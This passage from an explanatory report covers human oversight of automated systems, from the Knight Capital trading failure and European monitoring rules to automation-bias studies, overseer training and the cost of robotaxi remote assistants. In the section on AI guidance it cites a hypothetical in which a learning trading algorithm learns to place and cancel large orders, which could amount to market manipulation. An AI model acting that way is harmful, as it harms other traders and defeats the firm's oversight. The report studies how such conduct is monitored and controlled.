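The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, traced Knight's failure to an incomplete software installation. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to different markets. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to update one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to do so.

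The eighth server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem. Sending them to more people would hardly have helped, because reading them was not part of anyone's job. The SEC concluded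 that Knight could have prevented the failure by including the emails in its monitoring.

When trading began, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market after the customer orders were filled. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At the average pace of the failure, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

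Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people to watch it. It raised no alerts about the firm's financial exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for a serious incident, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made Power Peg start on those servers too.

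By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would still have lost around $50 million at that average rate. Staff could have greatly reduced the loss by acting sooner, but only an automatic limit could have kept it small.

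### American rules on controls and registration

Knight had broken the SEC's 2010 market-access rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not specify how many people must monitor trading.

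The certificate had little effect at Knight. Five months before the failure, the chief executive signed one that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting error and believed that the controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

A later American rule extended trader registration to people who build trading algorithms. In 2015 FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, worried that some of those responsible for the algorithms knew too little about securities regulation. It noted that a person who made the same trades by hand would have had to register as a trader. The SEC approved FINRA's proposal in 2016, and the requirement took effect on 30 January 2017.

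Under a FINRA rule amendment, people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm for trading shares and similar securities had to pass an examination, register as securities traders and take continuing education, according to Katten's *The SEC Approves a FINRA Rule Amendment* (2016). So did those who supervised or directed this work day to day. According to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, even a change of parameters could count as a significant modification, and the person who directed it then had to register.

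If one employee designed, programmed and modified an algorithm, only that employee had to register. Nobody had to register if a firm bought a finished algorithm from an outside developer, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment*. The rule was therefore weakest where a firm's own staff were likely to know least about how the algorithm worked. It also might not cover an employee who only watched alerts.

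The examination would probably not have prevented the Knight failure. The SEC excluded systems that only pass on whole orders, but Knight's router split orders, so its designers might well have had to register. But the technician who missed a server was probably not "primarily responsible" for the design. An examination on securities regulation also does not teach people to install software or disconnect a router.

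### What RTS 6 requires in Europe

European law goes further into the organisation of the work. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which also applies in the United Kingdom. It divides the work between software and staff and gives most tasks a time:

| Task | Who or what does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders outside set limits | Software | Before the order reaches the market |
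| Raise an alert about disorderly trading | Software | Within five seconds of the event |
| Respond to the alert | Trader in charge and independent risk staff | As soon as possible |
| Cancel unfilled orders in an emergency | Staff with access to the kill switch | Immediately |
| Raise an alert about possible manipulation | Surveillance software | Start of the next trading day, or its end if the process is partly manual |

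The article on staffing requires a firm to have "a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills". They need technical knowledge of the firm's trading systems and strategies, how to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal duties. The firm specifies the skills, which employees must have when they join or acquire through training. It must keep those skills up to date and evaluate them regularly.

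Training has to suit each employee's experience and responsibilities. For example, people involved in submitting orders must learn about order systems and market abuse. Risk and compliance staff need enough skill to follow up on automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge traders.

Compliance staff, who make sure the firm obeys the law, need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. They must be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details, and must at all times either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does.

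The trader in charge of an algorithm monitors its trading in real time, as does the risk management function or another independent group, which must not report to the trader. The trader knows what the algorithm should be doing but may lose money by stopping it. The two monitors have different knowledge and interests, unlike the paired monitors in Cymek's experiments, who made identical checks. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitors at all times, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contacts, including those for use outside trading hours.

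RTS 6 sets no headcount for monitoring. In practice, a firm needs at least two people on duty while it trades, because the trader cannot also be the independent monitor. If the market is open 8.5 hours a day, five days a week, filling the independent monitor's post takes about 1.25 employees who each work 34 hours a week. If it is open around the clock on those five days, the post takes about 3.5. These estimates don't account for the number of algorithms each monitor is responsible for, which may be five or 500.

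Some automatic limits make the firm less dependent on staff reacting quickly. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee switches it on again. If that person is slow, the algorithm stays off and the firm loses business. At Knight, by contrast, the router stayed on while staff searched for the fault, so the loss grew the longer they took.

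Employees can undermine automatic limits that are easy to override. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, therefore distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. Traders must not be able to override a hard block or get round it by splitting an order into smaller pieces. A soft block warns them earlier, and they can dismiss it. ESMA recommends that they should first have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, and that repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff. If traders set their own soft blocks, the firm should train them to choose suitable levels.

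### The UK review of ten firms

In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which reports how well ten firms that trade with their own money were meeting RTS 6. FCA officials read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

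All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. The main staffing weaknesses were in compliance and investigating possible market abuse.

Some firms had compliance staff with very strong technical knowledge, who questioned developers about how a new algorithm would behave in the market. At others, compliance staff knew too little to challenge trading behaviour effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the firm's own controls. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, including compliance training. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, which could cause delays when somebody has to stop one.

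In some cases a small number of staff handled a large volume of market-abuse alerts, and the FCA described significant pressure on resources, but it gave no staff numbers or alert counts. Such a team can quickly fall behind. For example, if a firm received 300 alerts a day and each took ten minutes to investigate, two people working eight hours each could investigate 96, and the other 204 would join the backlog every day. To finish all 300, they could spend only about three minutes on each.

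Such a backlog of alerts could let manipulation continue for weeks, or lead hurried employees to dismiss a genuine case. Some firms guarded against hasty decisions by having someone review a random sample of closed alerts. The backlog would not let a runaway algorithm continue, because other staff monitor trading in real time.

The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback and required two of them to provide attestations, or formal confirmations that they were making the necessary changes (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The ten included large, medium and small firms, but the FCA did not present them as a representative sample, so the findings do not show how common these weaknesses are across the industry.

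### Guidance on AI in 2026

Machine learning makes the required "general understanding" harder to achieve. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA's briefing applies the requirement to it. ESMA reasons that because compliance staff have to understand the algorithms, the algorithms should be explainable and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. Firms should also watch for small adjustments that add up to a major untested change. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting whenever a firm retrains a machine-learning component.

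Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* reports that firms should consider the risks of signals from advanced AI when they set their automatic limits. It adds that an alert may trigger a response decided in advance, such as switching off an algorithm in one market or altogether. With such a plan, monitors do not have to improvise in an emergency, as Knight's staff had to.

The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that attempts to interpret complex models will reach practical limits, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring what the models do. Someone monitoring a model may not know why it predicted a certain price but can still see how often its predictions were wrong. Such monitoring is a sensible basis for limits and alerts, but it is less helpful to a compliance officer who has to judge whether a newly retrained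 model might behave badly in conditions it has not yet encountered.

In one of the FMSB's hypothetical cases, two firms each use a learning algorithm to quote bond prices, and both algorithms withdraw their offers at once in response to the same market signal. Prices jump, although neither firm has necessarily broken one of its own limits. An algorithm might also learn to place and cancel large orders because this helps it trade, which could be illegal manipulation even if nobody intended it. Monitors would need to recognise this pattern, so the FMSB recommends separate controls to detect it. It also wants every learning algorithm to have one named owner for the code and another for its use in the business.

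The FMSB found in February 2026 that AI in trading still worked under human supervision, with limits independent of the AI. It based this finding on discussions with its members, who include firms that use these systems.

The FCA has also published AI guidance for financial services as a whole. In October 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). That month the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes them as help with applying the existing rules. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for companies that offer AI agents in financial services.

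### Competence requirements without a headcount

A cap on the number of algorithms per monitor would be hard to apply in trading. ESMA warns that one firm may treat its trading in many products and markets as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands. If the law allowed 50 strategies per monitor, a firm could comply by describing its strategies differently. The number of algorithms is also a poor measure of the work involved, because one kill switch can stop them all, but alerts have to be investigated one by one.

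RTS 6 does not specify how many people a firm needs, which makes it harder to tell when a firm has too few. Each firm defines the skills it needs and assesses itself every year, and the regulator may discover a shortage only when it inspects the firm. RTS 6 requires software to raise an alert within five seconds but sets no fixed deadline for a person to respond.

The firms in the UK review did better on automatic controls than on compliance knowledge. One possible reason is that a requirement to block certain orders is easier to meet than a requirement to have staff with a "general understanding". Another is that a runaway algorithm loses the firm's own money, while market manipulation mostly harms other traders. If the second reason is right, more precise wording alone would not make firms spend more on investigating alerts.

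There is little evidence on how well the European rules prevent failures. RTS 6 already applied when a flash crash, a sudden and brief fall in prices, hit Nordic markets in 2022. ESMA and national regulators then examined firms' automatic controls. They found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. They did not measure how many incidents monitoring staff had stopped.

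Regulators could test whether staffing is sufficient without setting a required number of monitors. They could require firms to report how long alerts go unanswered and to hold unannounced drills in which monitors have to stop a simulated runaway algorithm. A drill at Knight would probably have revealed that the staff had no procedure for disconnecting the router.

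## Which qualifications and training improve oversight

Passing the American examination for people who build trading algorithms, which covers securities regulation, does not show that someone will notice when an automated system is wrong. Nor does a remote assistant's driving licence, which shows that the person can drive. Besides a credential in the underlying task, an employer or regulator can require knowledge of how the system fails, practice at intervening, or repeated testing on the job. The evidence favours letting trainees experience failures and testing people at work, although the training experiments are small.

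### A credential in the underlying task

A radiologist can check the software's conclusion against their own reading of the scan, which a layperson cannot do. Experts should therefore find it easier to reject wrong advice.

Experienced people are better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but they still follow a lot of it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

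| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as beginners but still made the wrong call more than half the time. Part of the gap between the two columns may exist because correct suggestions helped.

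*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found that software errors influenced inexperienced radiologists more than very experienced ones. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. When the software marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers firmly ruled out an aneurysm in 23% of their ratings, compared with 63% without the software. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without it. Each experience group had only three people, so one unusually sceptical specialist could have changed the result. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern, with wrong AI feedback reducing accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

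Experts also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tend to follow poor ones.

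In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept wrong AI verdicts and override correct ones. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong and gave only a verdict, tutors misjudged 66% of cases and laypeople 76%. Without AI, they misjudged 52% and 54% of such cases. But the tutors also overrode many correct verdicts, and their overall accuracy was lower than the laypeople's, at 71% compared with 75%.

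The tutors had little experience, and their average age was 22. Without AI, they judged praise no better than the laypeople did, so their training had evidently not given them an advantage in this task. An employer who requires a credential should therefore first check that holders are better than others at the judgement the job involves.

### Teaching people how AI fails

A course can teach overseers that language models invent facts or that cameras misread signs in low sun. This should help them check more often and know where to look, but they still have to recognise each error when it occurs.

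*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

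Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for colleagues who received error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger, because the average includes three cases with sound advice.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Physicians without the training might have lost more than 14 points, or just as many.

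Training can also teach people to judge their own ability, so that they know when to rely on help. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. A tutorial reduced the error in self-assessment by about a third among those who had misjudged their own performance. But there was no sign that it helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, since accuracy when the advice was wrong changed by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

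In the flight simulation that compared pairs with solo operators, a short lesson on over-reliance made errors from giving automated advice too much weight less common but did not eliminate them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from giving such advice too much weight, which is too pessimistic if it means that lessons never help.

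### Letting trainees experience failures

People may take a warning more seriously once they have seen the system fail. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that it could fail. The researchers then recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis.

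Participants who had experienced failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not remove it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that those who did had generally checked too little.

The effect was also narrow. In a 2006 report, the same three researchers found that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check the system more often while the aid reported no fault (cited in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). The trainees had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still relied on it to alert them to faults.

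In a later study, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told 23 engineering students that a fault-diagnosis aid could fail, but only about half practised with an aid that missed two out of ten faults. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly for the first nine faults, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Only heard that the aid could fail | Experienced missed faults in training |
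|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

With about ten people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the first difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault because the other group had learned from a single failure to watch for more, but on a real system that failure might cause an accident.

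Practice with missed faults did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Students who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. But one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it. More checking would not have helped these students unless they also learned to interpret the readings.

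Trainees therefore need to experience each important type of failure. A robotaxi assistant should practise with a car that misreads a school bus and with one that shows an outdated picture. If the job includes monitoring, the assistant also needs practice with a car that is in trouble but sends no request for help. An assistant who practises with only one of these failures may remain as trusting as before about the others.

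### Practice at taking over

An overseer who notices a failure still has to respond correctly and in time. When automation does the routine work, people practise less and may lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

Manzey and colleagues tested for this effect with 56 engineering students in the life-support simulation. Some worked without help. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out the whole repair after the student confirmed it. The aids improved performance while they worked, but students with the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual control when it failed.

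An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite. When the aid failed completely, people coped better if it had previously acted on its own unless they vetoed it, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues consider this result hard to interpret because time pressure differed between the groups and practice had a strong effect. The result is still a reason to design work so that overseers keep thinking through problems, even when the software carries out the solution.

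Neither experiment involved driving, where a person may have to take over within two seconds. Takeover training has to prepare drivers to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out. If an instructor warns that a fault is coming, the driver practises only the response. The safety driver in Tempe had practised on a closed track with dummies that crossed the road, but was looking at a phone when a pedestrian crossed.

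A more realistic exercise would introduce an unannounced fault after a long, uneventful drive on a closed track. The instructor could record when the driver looked at the hazard, when they first reacted and whether they reacted correctly. A driver who notices at once but steers the wrong way needs more practice at the controls, while one who notices three seconds late may need shorter stints behind the wheel or a camera that detects inattention.

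### How airports test screeners with fake threats

Airport screeners look for weapons they almost never encounter in real bags. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Typically, 1% to 4% of bags get a fake threat. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it.

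At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who miss too many fake threats must retrain and pass an image test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

The strongest evidence that these scores are valid comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fake threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise the average detection rate of 79% to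 about 85%.

An employer needs many test cases to compare individuals fairly, because some fake threats are much harder to find than others. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average screener found fewer than 90% of them. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts its new reliability:

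new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Doubling the test to 200 fake threats gives a reliability of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the employee, such as compulsory retraining. A screener at this airport saw 345 fake threats in an average half-year, which was usually enough to reach 0.8. But as scores rose over the four years, the screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 fake threats, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many.

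The scores also overstate screeners' performance. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The effect on scores appears to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated from a later experiment with 83 screeners that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without badly aligned images. A larger problem is that the airport's system did not record how often screeners stopped harmless bags by mistake, so someone who reported almost every bag would get an excellent score.

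Whether fake threats keep people alert to rare targets is less certain. In one artificial baggage task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Test cases with fake targets can counter this by making targets seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that test cases with feedback reliably reduced misses, but its results suggest that the fake targets must resemble the real ones.

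Other experiments were less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved. Fake threats are therefore better established as a way to measure detection than to improve it.

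### How often to retrain

The training experiments lasted hours or days, so they cannot show how quickly an unused skill fades. Aviation regulators still have to decide how often to retrain and test staff. The UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires X-ray screeners to recertify at least every three years, with an image test and a review of their performance at work. Employers must also evaluate each screener every six months. Screeners need six hours of image training and testing every six months, unless they train on the job with a large enough set of fake threats. Some other security staff must retrain before returning to a task they have not performed for more than six months.

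Waymo also recertifies its remote assistants every six months. These intervals are reasonable starting points, but they are administrative choices and do not show that skills last that long.

An employer could work out how often staff need retraining by testing different groups one, three and six months after training. Testing the same group each time would hide the decline in skill, because each test is also practice. If the groups handle 90%, 86% and 78% of simulated emergencies correctly and the employer requires 85%, staff would need to retrain about every three months. The interval should depend on the task, since a drone coordinator may reroute flights every day but go a year without losing a radio link.

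A software change can also make training out of date. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment with 100 people. For one group, the AI adviser's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. That group's share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% in the next five rounds, then rose to 33% in the last five. The players' own first choices did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from following the adviser. Few software updates are that bad, but overseers should practise with a new version's known faults before they supervise it, even if their certificates are still valid.

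### Do results from students apply to professionals?

Most of the training experiments used engineering students who had known the system for a few hours. Professionals have more experience and more to lose from a mistake, so they may start out more careful, which would leave less for training to improve.

The studies of physicians and radiologists show that they, like students, can follow wrong advice. Liu also measured people's accuracy before and after they saw wrong advice. It fell from 51% to 44% among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, and from 51% to 34% among 244 laypeople judging art. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain why accuracy fell less in the dermatology group.

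Work can also make professionals more likely to defer to software. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on the software's findings, even when they doubted them, a worry that students in a laboratory don't have. The experiments are good evidence that experiencing one type of failure may not prepare people for another. But the size of the benefit could be quite different after six months in a control room, and only tests at work can measure it.

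### A test of detection and intervention

A certificate for 40 hours of training shows that someone attended. For a robotaxi assistant, a test of performance could work like this:

1. Over several days, the candidate handles 500 simulated requests on the normal interface. In 100 of them the software is wrong, the picture is outdated or the car has overlooked a hazard.
2. In some cases, the candidate records an answer before seeing the software's recommendation and can then change it.
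3. The candidate has to act, for example by choosing a path, keeping the car stopped or calling a specialist. Examiners score whether the action was right and came in time.
4. Examiners also count how often the candidate intervened when nothing was wrong.

Examiners can use the answers given before and after the recommendation to calculate Liu's measure, the change in accuracy on cases where the advice is wrong. If a candidate is right in 80% of these cases beforehand and 65% afterwards, the wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. A candidate who scores 65% both times has a different problem and needs training in the task itself. Recording an answer first may make people more careful, so examiners should not require it in every case.

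The test must also measure whether the candidate uses correct advice. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). Without this measure and the count of needless interventions, a candidate could pass by distrusting everything.

The score should count only the faults a candidate handles correctly, so a candidate who notices 90 of the 100 faults but handles 72 correctly should score 72%. Using more faults also makes a weak candidate less likely to pass by luck. With a pass mark of 80%, a candidate who can handle only 70% of faults would pass a test with 20 faults almost one time in four, but would pass a test with 100 faults less than one time in fifty.

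Faults are far more common in such a test than at work, so candidates will probably be more alert than on a quiet night shift. The employer should therefore keep planting requests on the job, making sure that no real car acts on the replies. If an assistant handles 100 requests a shift and 2% are planted, the employer will have 100 results after 50 shifts, or about ten weeks. If people who scored well on the test do not catch more planted faults than the others, the employer needs a different test.

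## How cost affects the number and location of overseers

Training and testing overseers costs money, but most of the expense is usually their working time. The cost per vehicle falls as each person serves more vehicles:

cost per vehicle-hour = labour cost per hour / vehicles per overseer

The table assumes a labour cost of $30 an hour. It also gives the average wait for help if one overseer works alone and each vehicle makes a one-minute request every two hours.

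| Vehicles per overseer | Cost per vehicle-hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 1% | None |
| 10 | $3.00 | 8% | 5 seconds |
| 40 | $0.75 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 80 | $0.38 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 100 | $0.30 | 83% | 5 minutes |

Increasing the number of vehicles per overseer from one to ten saves $27 per vehicle-hour, but increasing it from 40 to 80 saves only 38 cents and quadruples the average wait for an overseer. The waits would be shorter with a large pool of overseers.

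The incentive to cut staff is greatest where each system has its own overseer. If overseers are paid $30 an hour, Uber's change from two people to one in each test car would have saved $30 per vehicle-hour. At the same wage, a company with one overseer for every 40 vehicles would save only 75 cents per vehicle-hour by dismissing all its overseers.

For Waymo, 70 assistants on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000 a week at the assumed rate, or 88 cents for each of its 400,000 weekly trips. Doubling their number would add 88 cents per trip.

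### When another overseer is worth the cost

A company that wants to minimise its total costs should add an overseer as long as the expected loss this avoids exceeds the cost of employing that person. If L(n) is the expected loss per hour with n overseers on duty, and w is the hourly labour cost, it should add one more when:

L(n) − L(n + 1) > w

Suppose a robotaxi company expects these losses from crashes, blocked roads and abandoned trips:

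| Overseers on duty | Expected loss per hour | Loss avoided by the last overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | – |
| 6 | $300 | $100 |
| 7 | $240 | $60 |
| 8 | $205 | $35 |
| 9 | $185 | $20 |
| 10 | $172 | $13 |

At $30 an hour, the company should employ eight, because the ninth would avoid only $20 of losses.

Suppose instead that outsiders, such as bus passengers stuck behind a stalled car, bear 60% of the loss. The sixth overseer still cuts the company's losses by $40 an hour, but the seventh would cut them by only $24, less than the $30 hourly wage, so the company stops at six. Compared with employing eight, this saves it $60 an hour in wages but raises total losses by $95. Fines, compensation claims and the threat of losing a licence can correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm.

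Even a company that bears the whole loss from serious accidents may misjudge that loss if the accidents are rare. Filling one post around the clock costs about $263,000 a year. If the post prevents one crash every 20 years that would cost the company $10 million, it saves an average of $500,000 a year and is worth keeping. But if the company cuts the post, there is a 78% chance that no such crash will happen in the next five years. Managers would then see $1.3 million in savings and no crash, and could easily conclude that the post was unnecessary.

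Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose. An uninsured start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only that much in a $10 million crash. Its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so cutting the post would save it money even though the crash would cost others far more.

### Cruise's staff and its shutdown

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. They intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to a passage quoted on Nexa (2023), an Italian mailing list on internet policy. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that reducing this further would save little money (Techyes).

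These figures are compatible if most of the 1.5 workers did other jobs. If each car needed an assistant 4% of the time and assistants were busy 70% of the time, one assistant could serve about 17 cars. Covering every hour of the week would take about 0.3 employees per car.

Marcus argued in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that no commercial service could make a profit if it needed remote operators that often. The cost of remote assistance alone does not support this. At 4%, it would be about $1.70 per vehicle-hour, compared with $30 for a driver. The cost of the whole operations staff is a more serious problem. If each car drove 100 hours a week and each employee worked 34, then 1.5 workers per car would cost about $15 per vehicle-hour, half as much as a driver. *Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) called the economics the most devastating part of the Times article, apart from the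 safety problems.

Cruise had already stopped driverless operations when the article appeared. On 2 October, one of its cars had wrongly classified a crash as a side collision and begun to pull over, dragging a person underneath. An internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistants saw (Fortune (2024)). California officials accused Cruise of leaving out key facts about the crash and revoked its permits, and Vogt resigned in November (Fortune (2023)). In December, Cruise (2023) cut 24% of its full-time staff, saying its slower plans required fewer people in the field and in commercial operations.

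Overseers' wages were a small part of Cruise's finances. General Motors lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, before the crash, according to The Robot Report. At $30 an hour, 1.5 workers for each of Cruise's 400 cars would have cost about $9 million that quarter, just over 1% of the loss. None of this shows that Cruise had too few overseers, or that more would have prevented the injury.

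### Contractors and overseas staff

A company can also spend less by hiring where wages are lower. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that outside firms oversee them under its direct supervision. Waymo presents the mix of locations as a way to run a global service around the clock. The time difference may help, since midnight in Phoenix is three in the afternoon in Manila.

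None of the seven robotaxi and truck companies that answered Markey disclosed what it pays its assistants. If 35 of Waymo's 70 assistants on duty cost $10 an hour instead of $30, Waymo would save about 29 cents per trip. Tesla and Aurora use their own employees in the United States as assistants, and Interiano says Aurora's can receive bonuses and company shares.

Wage figures are easier to find for content moderation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reported that some moderators employed by the contractor Teleperformance in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022. Moderators in the UK earned about £2,000. One British moderator's pay would cover eight Colombian moderators on the lowest reported wage, not counting the contractor's fee and other costs.

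Lower wages don't have to weaken oversight. In the example above, the company that bears 40% of the loss would employ eight overseers instead of six if each cost $10 an hour and they were equally good. But a company may employ the same number of people and keep the savings, or the new staff may miss things local staff would notice. A Colombian moderator, for example, may understand Mexican slang well but not a threat phrased in Glasgow dialect. A contractor paid per decision also has a reason to hurry its staff.

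### Replacing moderators with AI

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in the UK. It wanted to concentrate the work in fewer locations and use more AI, according to Ammon News' *TikTok to lay off hundreds of UK content moderators*, a repost of BBC reporting. Some of the jobs would go to other European offices or outside contractors rather than to AI.

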